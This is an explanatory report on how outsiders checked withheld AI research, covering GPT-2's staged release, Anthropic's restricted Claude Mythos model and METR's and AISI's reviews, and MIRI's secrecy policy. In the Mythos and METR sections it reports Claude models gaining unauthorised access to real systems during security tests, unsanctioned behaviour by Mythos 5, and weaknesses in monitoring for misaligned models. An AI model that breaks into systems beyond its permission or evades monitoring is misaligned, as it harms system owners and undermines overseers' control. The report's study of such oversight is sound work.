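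| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and a final report |

### What researchers learned during the delay

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions before their release. It negotiated at length with prospective partners and concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), included results from two of the groups.

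Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They first used samples that a person had picked as the best, and 72% of one group of readers found these credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Because this selection hid how often the model failed, they repeated the study with 300 stories, cleaned up only by a simple program, from each of the three largest versions. For each version, 200 people read a story about North Korea and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model.

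The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited this result in November as a reason to release the full model. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to be significant in a bigger survey. They also found that the full model's best stories scored higher. Many readers excused factual mistakes because the story seemed plausible, and none said they thought a machine had written it.

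Within about three months, partners with access had corrected an impression left by OpenAI's August report. The report had described cases in which the 774-million-parameter version wrote better than the full model, but the repeat study also showed that the full model was generally better.

Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than it first looked. A simple detector, tested on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts, classified 88% correctly when the smallest model wrote the GPT-2 texts, but only 74% when the largest did. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, respectively, when the models were limited to their 40 most likely words at each step. The detector that OpenAI released in November was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model.

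That is still too low for a website to rely on. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts, and a detector labelled 95% of both human and machine posts correctly. It would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 written by people, so more than four-fifths of the flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

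OpenAI found that detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on a larger model's text. Researchers who had seen only the early releases would therefore have been poorly prepared to detect the full model's text. The samples of that text that OpenAI published in May helped, because outsiders could study them without being able to run the model.

The other partner with published results, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. The resulting models picked up each ideology's vocabulary and arguments. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. Investigators could therefore suspect machine-written text if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of a group's posts.

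### Two student replicas

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them, and it said the conversations were difficult because they concerned private systems. Two replication attempts by students are better documented.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in spring 2019. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) estimates that the project took 200 hours and cost €600 to €800, on top of computing time that Google provided free. He had never worked with this type of model. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

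The replica was much weaker than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely words. The last column gives the best results before GPT-2, as OpenAI listed them in February.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's replica | Record before GPT-2 |
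|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last words of long passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The replica scored worse on all three tests than the previous records, which GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy doubted that it could write even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blamed differences in his training setup and admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in his evaluation, such as testing the model on texts it had seen in training.

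Leahy published his case for releasing the model on 6 June and corrected this error on 13 June. The correction in the botulism case had taken 14 months. Leahy had made his code and samples public, and OpenAI, which had the original model, helped him compare his version with it.

Leahy also decided that week not to release the model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a LessWrong post that quotes his essays at length, describes how he changed his mind. He talked for an hour with three OpenAI researchers, who impressed him but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him by arguing more generally that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, even when those concerns proved mistaken.

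The LessWrong post praised Leahy for avoiding the unilateralist's curse by asking for objections before acting alone. One commenter argued more cynically that because his replica had failed, Leahy had little to gain from releasing it, and an essay on responsibility was a more flattering way out. The post's author replied that Leahy's reasons seemed sound and that attention from well-known researchers had not been enough to change his mind. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic, so it is weak evidence that persuasion would stop someone who had a working model. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had not gone public, so going public did help Leahy hear the other side.

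Two master's students at Brown University released a full-size replica in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the replica scored about as well as the original on most tests and cost around $50,000 in computing time. The students had no previous experience with language models, and they released theirs partly to show how many others could do the same. They had tried several times to get details of the training and evaluation from OpenAI, without success, so they couldn't be sure they had filtered their data the same way.

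### Did the delay prevent misuse?

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working code and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. This is a mild example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard, and OpenAI helped cause it by announcing the danger.

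Nine months with little sign of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Events after August favour the second explanation. By then anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version, which readers found almost as credible as the full model, and the Brown students' replica was public too. If lack of access had been the main obstacle, some misuse should have appeared that autumn, but in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of it. However, a few months is a short test, and public forums reveal little about what skilled criminals or governments are doing.

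The delay was also poorly suited to stopping the most capable groups. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that an organisation could build its own version for about $100,000. He thought the most likely culprit was a foreign government trying to influence an election, which could easily afford that. OpenAI likewise expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, but as far as it could tell, these people had no serious plans. They would also have needed to check the output by hand, because GPT-2 could not reliably produce convincing messages.

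By autumn, safety was no longer OpenAI's main reason for withholding the full model. Other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was keeping to its schedule to provide a "test case" of a complete staged release.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on the decision five years later, after moving to Anthropic. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with financial traders, who may be right about what will happen but are seldom right about when. On this view, OpenAI was right that machines would one day write convincing propaganda cheaply but wrong to expect it from GPT-2. Willison added that by 2024, training a GPT-2-class model cost about $20.

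### Amazement in the press, irritation among researchers

In the first days, Howard found that journalists and the lay people he spoke to were amazed and worried, while most academics who worked on language were unimpressed. The academics said that GPT-2 was only a bigger version of an existing model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the most important step. He could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model, because publishing it would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

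The headlines were dramatic. The student newspaper RubicOnline (2026) recalls a Guardian headline with the words "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also had an alarming title, although it reported a range of expert opinions.

The suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity had some basis. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that OpenAI had let journalists use the model before other researchers could, and that getting attention helped it raise money. He believed its staff were sincere but conceded that outsiders had to take this on trust. The sarcasm of famous researchers troubled him more, because he feared it would teach newcomers to dismiss the social effects of their work.

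Critics also objected that they could not check OpenAI's claims. They could partly check the claims about the model's abilities, because OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many tries each showcased sample had taken, which Lowe had seldom seen in other papers. The claim that the full model was too risky to publish was much harder to check. The digital rights group EFF doubted that any single laboratory could judge the effects of its own work objectively, and wanted independent researchers to take part in such decisions.

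*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports the same grievance. Many researchers thought they could help identify GPT-2's risks if they could study the model. OpenAI chose to prevent the model's spread when that conflicted with giving more researchers access.

The exclusion may have done less harm to defensive research than critics feared. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own text, so withholding them mainly slowed countermeasures. But OpenAI's best detector, released that November, used a different kind of model that cannot easily generate text, and it beat detectors built from GPT-2 models of the same size. Outsiders could have built a similar detector from the sample texts OpenAI had published in May. Those samples were less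 useful for other questions, such as how the full model would respond to new prompts or further training.

### A rehearsal, or a precedent for secrecy?

OpenAI's supporters mostly defended the delay as practice for higher-stakes research. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did. But he argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that researchers should settle how to handle dangerous systems while the stakes were low. He was answering The Gradient's *OpenAI*, which urged OpenAI to publish the model and called withholding it unnecessary for safety and harmful to research. Clark likewise told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if there were none.

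Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Other developers followed it for a while. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their own text generator, Grover, and the companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also limited what they released.

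The staged release also exposed practical problems. Before its announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were close to building similar systems, and it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had progressed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers could report unflattering results without fear of losing access. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report, later described how Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The company first let people use the model on its own servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

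Critics who feared that the staged release would set a precedent for closed research could cite OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. Researchers and developers used GPT-3 through an online platform that OpenAI controlled, which Shevlane considers a more radical break with open publication than the staged release. The staged release may have made this change easier to justify, but OpenAI might well have restricted GPT-3 anyway, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep valuable models to themselves.

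### The comparison in 2026

Seven years later, commentators brought up GPT-2 again when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* said that the industry had "rolled its eyes" in 2019, but that Anthropic's case was stronger because it could point to thousands of software vulnerabilities the model had found. OpenAI had been able to offer only samples and a list of possible misuses.

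Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, drew the opposite lesson after Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he called the restriction a repeat of an old routine and noted that Clark and Dario Amodei, both now at Anthropic, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Their involvement in both cases doesn't settle their motives, because people who sincerely feared misuse would also urge caution twice. The public release doesn't settle them either, since a staged release is supposed to end with the public getting the model.

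The Decoder and Marcus both wrote as though OpenAI had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". OpenAI did not use those words in its 2019 announcement. It cited "concerns about malicious applications" and acknowledged that its release decision might be wrong. The stronger wording makes the release nine months later look like a bigger retreat than it was.

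## How have outsiders checked claims about AI systems they cannot use?

People who doubted OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 could at least download a small version. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected partners, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Everyone else had to judge that claim from fixed bugs, other people's tests and Anthropic's own documents. A few months later METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version of an Anthropic risk report. METR came away with a lower opinion of the company's monitoring because of examples that were missing from the public version.

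### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its partners in Project Glasswing would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before other people had anything similar. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic covered $100 million of their usage costs. The model's skill came from general training in coding and reasoning, not from training on security tasks, so other developers of coding models could expect the same result.

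Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, which are working ways of using a flaw, than about the flaws themselves. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks was the company's greatest concern and a main reason for restricting it. When Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

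Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found those Firefox flaws itself, and Mozilla had already fixed them. The case for the restriction therefore depended on the exploits, which were harder for outsiders to check.

### What outsiders could confirm

The programmer Simon Willison checked one claim about Claude Mythos against public records. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had said in a company video that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a server. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) describes finding a matching fix, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's list of corrections. He then looked up the source code's history and found that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old.

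This is good evidence because OpenBSD's own developers had accepted the flaw as real and published the fix two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, but it does not show how much people helped the model. Willison also looked for a Linux flaw that Carlini had mentioned, but found only a possible match.

Willison also had reason to believe the company because maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had recently described receiving large numbers of bug reports written with AI. A few months earlier such reports had mostly been rubbish, but now many were correct. Neither maintainer mentioned Mythos in the remarks Willison quotes, so their experience is better evidence that AI is improving at finding bugs in general than that Anthropic is far ahead, as it claims.

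Outsiders could not check most of the thousands of flaws in April. About 99% were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and Anthropic had not reported how many had been validated. It had a strong reason not to describe the unfixed flaws, since attackers could have used the descriptions. But the few flaws that outsiders could examine were not a random sample, because Carlini's team had started with operating systems and Anthropic chose which examples to publicise.

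Secrecy blocked correction less here than in the botulism case. The California team could withhold its strain and still claim that no antitoxin worked against it. To get a flaw fixed, Anthropic had to show it to the people who maintained the software, and they could tell whether it was real. Each fix also gave the public something new to check.

Once a flaw is fixed, outsiders can also test whether a public model could have found it by giving that model the old code. A success can be misleading if the tester supplies only the relevant lines, which does much of the searching for the model, or if the model was trained after the fix, since its training data may describe the flaw. A success without these problems would suggest that attackers already had a tool that could find the flaw, and so that the restriction was protecting less than it seemed to. It would not show that Anthropic had made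 up its discovery.

Outsiders can also use benchmarks to compare systems more broadly. Epoch AI, a research group, collected the public evidence shortly after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

Outsiders could hardly have found some errors. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic clarified in the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Only someone with inside knowledge could have known how much the testers had covered. Anthropic also corrected its long technical description of the model, updating the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report. Eleos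 could have spotted that error.

### Tests by the British government

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It had run the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

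AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports further improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text, and larger improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already advancing fast. The evaluation supported the claim that mattered most for the restriction without relying on Anthropic's figures.

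Press reports disagreed about what the tests of Claude Mythos showed. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported a finding that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. If Quinn is right, the second account is too strong, because the tests did not settle the question.

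A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the results. The new version completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, but they are enough to show that the model could complete both networks. Because the institute still had access, it could update its finding within weeks.

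### Access and evidence up to December

Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It then gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. American export controls interrupted their access, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the government approved. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version is still available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

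The public can use a version of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit what it will do in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Outsiders can therefore check most of what Anthropic says about the underlying model, but not its claims about the abilities that led to the restriction.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* found "elements of a publicity stunt" in the launch but allowed that the caution might be justified. In May, Jowers (2026) told security planners to look past the marketing in *Mythos or mirage*, a post on an Airbus blog, arguing that excitement about machine learning usually ends in a "sobering reality check".

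The model's abilities did not disappoint in this way. Its results were stronger in AISI's second test than in the first, and later versions kept improving. Anthropic reports scores of 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark named after a public catalogue of software flaws.

The sceptics were closer to the truth about how unusual the model was. GPT-5.5 equalled it on some tests within months. Anthropic's more widely available Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards, scored 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery, above Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had written in April that such abilities would soon spread and that it was restricting the model to give defenders a head start.

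Outsiders cannot tell how much that head start helped. GPT-5.5 may have caused no catastrophe because the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or because partners had fixed the worst flaws and OpenAI's safeguards worked. The companies are also hard to rank, partly because each laboratory's score on CyScenarioBench, another cyber benchmark in Anthropic's results, comes from a different set of tasks.

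### What METR could see in the risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the main change was that Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. The public version also included unfavorable information, such as the contractor chats run with the filters off.

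Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that ran through all their behaviour. It also argued that if a model did try to cause harm, safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage. An appendix describes the monitoring and its limitations.

METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect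 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Two people could read the same argument, one with the examples and one without, and disagree about how well the monitoring worked. They would probably still agree about the overall risk in July, because the models' limited capabilities were enough to keep it low, but they would disagree about the risk from a more capable model.

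Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a current model attempts a catastrophe it is capable of causing. A reader who thinks monitoring would stop 90% of such attempts would put the remaining risk at 1 in 10,000, while one who thinks it would stop half would put it at 1 in 2,000. Both might call that low. If the chance of an attempt rises to 1 in 10 with a later model, their estimates become 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, and the second reader has a much stronger reason than the first to want the model delayed.

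Careful readers of the public version already had some grounds for doubt. A newsletter commentary, also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case from that version in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Readers could learn from METR's review that the full evidence was worse, but not how much worse. Examples of monitoring failures might help a person or a model evade monitoring, so there can be a good reason to withhold them. The redaction still made monitoring look better to the public than to people who had read everything.

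Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report for their review, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to cut any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions, only minor points such as wording. But if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known the review existed.

### A speed-up of almost two

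A second pair of METR reviews, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research could leave less time to notice and fix safety problems. In this case, the main difference between the public and private versions was a number.

The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

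The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. A reader could easily have thought the estimate was 1.3 or 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility the public wording barely suggested.

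According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason if faster competitors make the world more dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same cuts.

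METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In November, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew that they could not judge the argument from the published text alone. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore mostly judge that report's argument from the published text.

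### What privileged reviewers have caught

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who has both can judge whether the full argument holds and whether the redactions are misleading.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and it thought the survey was weak evidence anyway because it was small and because of how it was framed. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

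METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those areas. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) also gained confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident.

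Restricting a model to a few hundred organisations removes much of this evidence, because millions of other users can't report surprising behaviour. The August report also covered an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. Reviewers with privileged access are most needed for such models, but they also have less outside evidence for checking what the company shows them.

Preparing material for a reviewer can expose a mistake. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts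 for METR, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The public count was therefore wrong for about six weeks. The incidents are also relevant to the question AISI left open in April. They show that Claude models could break into some real systems, but not that the models could break into well-defended ones.

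### Who chooses the checker?

All these checks depended to some extent on Anthropic's cooperation, but they gave the checkers different amounts of freedom.

| Checker | Who chooses it | What it can see | Who may publish disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | Anthropic | The model and the flaws it finds in their software | Partners, within the terms of their agreements |
| AISI | The British government runs it, and Anthropic gave it early access | The model's results on AISI's own tests | AISI, which publishes its own results |
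| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic | The internal risk report | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed or cut the review |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic | The internal report and extensive other private data | METR, which could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts |

Partners are well placed to tell whether the flaws in their own products are real, but they have reasons not to criticise. They receive an expensive tool for free, and describing an unfixed flaw would endanger their own customers. Anthropic promised to share the programme's findings, so the public hears about them largely from the company whose claims are in question.

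AISI is the most independent of the three, because it designs its own tests and does not need Anthropic's approval to exist. It has also published an unflattering report of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during its testing. But because AISI measures what a model can do, it could not have found the miscounted survey answer or the missing examples of weak monitoring. Finding those required access to Anthropic's internal evidence.

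METR had that access, but critics doubt that it is independent enough to use it well. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, and quoted its disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

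METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would have done none of this. But in all three months METR also agreed that the risk was low or very low. If that was correct, an independent reviewer would have agreed too, so these reviews can't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Anthropic would then have the most to lose from publication, and METR would still depend on Anthropic for access.

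## What happened to alignment research that MIRI kept private?

MIRI, an AI alignment nonprofit, stopped publishing most of its research in November 2018. Outsiders then had to rely on MIRI's own account of how the work was going, without the kind of public assessment that METR could give of Anthropic's private evidence. In 2020, MIRI reported that its main private project had largely failed.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

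Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. This produces capable models that nobody fully understands, and MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could align a very powerful one with human interests. In 2017 they began looking for a different foundation for AI, designed to be understandable from the start. The work involved a lot of programming, and Soares (2018) said in *2018 Update* that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

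Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for the new policy. One was that alignment research might speed up dangerous AI, and nobody could tell in advance which results would do so. He thought MIRI should spread its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. The results might instead be more like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the invention of machine learning. Publishing results of that kind might do harm many years later, so Soares favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. Keeping results private by default also meant that one optimistic researcher could not release a hazardous idea alone, which is the danger in the unilateralist's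 curse.

Soares's other main reason was that researchers who expected to publish tended to "flinch away" from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. He feared that these included most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that discussions would stay private. Researchers, including Soares, reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions there. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea and worry about its safety only if someone wanted to publish it.

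This is plausible, but the evidence for it was weak. It came from the researchers' own impressions, and they could have felt freer without having better ideas.

Soares also thought that outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, and that explaining them would take time from research. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations that others could use. He expected the policy to reduce outside feedback and make it harder to recruit staff and raise money. He called these drawbacks substantial, but predicted that, on balance, the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly.

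Axios described the policy as the most extreme response it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. But there were exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that his research would stay public by default.

### Can a group learn more by sharing less?

Soares worried about self-censorship. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had found that openness might also hurt research because a group that shares everything can settle on the wrong answer too early. His *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already know how well the old treatment works, so they learn something only when one of them tries the new treatment.

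Suppose the new treatment is better. The four researchers initially put the probability of this at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Both happen to get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

Each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers hear about both results, they multiply their odds by four-ninths. The most optimistic researcher's estimate then falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others' estimates fall further below one half. Everyone goes back to the old treatment and nobody produces more evidence about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

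If the most optimistic researcher had known only about their own result, their estimate would have fallen to about 0.56. They would have tried the new treatment again and might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each simulated researcher started with a random estimate and repeatedly chose a treatment, observed the results and updated their estimate using their own data and their neighbours'. A run ended when everyone had abandoned the new treatment or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that it was better. He compared three networks:

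- In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of the two people next to them.
- A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everybody.
- In a complete network, everyone sees everything.

In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. He recommended limiting information only if the network stayed connected.

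Zollman had made the problem very hard by setting the old treatment's success rate at 50% and the new one's at 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of his model with other values. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

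Larger groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle found it in every run but took an average of 1,977. Sharing less helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the options were nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues thought other remedies were better, such as having some stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular option. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract is milder.

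Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the benefit of limiting information depends on how difficult the problem is. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which people searching together for good solutions sometimes did better when they knew less about one another's attempts. But he warns that limiting information slows agreement and can leave a community polarised.

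Alignment research in 2018 may have been within the narrow range where sharing less helps in Zollman's model, since it had few researchers, little data and no easy way to tell a promising approach from a dead end. But the model is a poor defence of MIRI's policy. Its sparse networks are more reliable because they are slower, whereas Soares wanted secrecy because MIRI was in a hurry. The researchers in the model also get trial results that eventually show which treatment is better. MIRI had no comparable test, and Soares admitted that its claims of progress rested mostly on abstract arguments.

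A later model is closer to MIRI's situation, because MIRI could still read what everyone else published. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, divided a community into one group that shared its results with everyone and another that shared only among its own members. In more than 92% of the settings tested, the secretive group found the truth more often than a fully open community did. It also did better than the open group. Its members benefited from the experiments of the open group, which saw less evidence and so took longer to settle and kept exploring.

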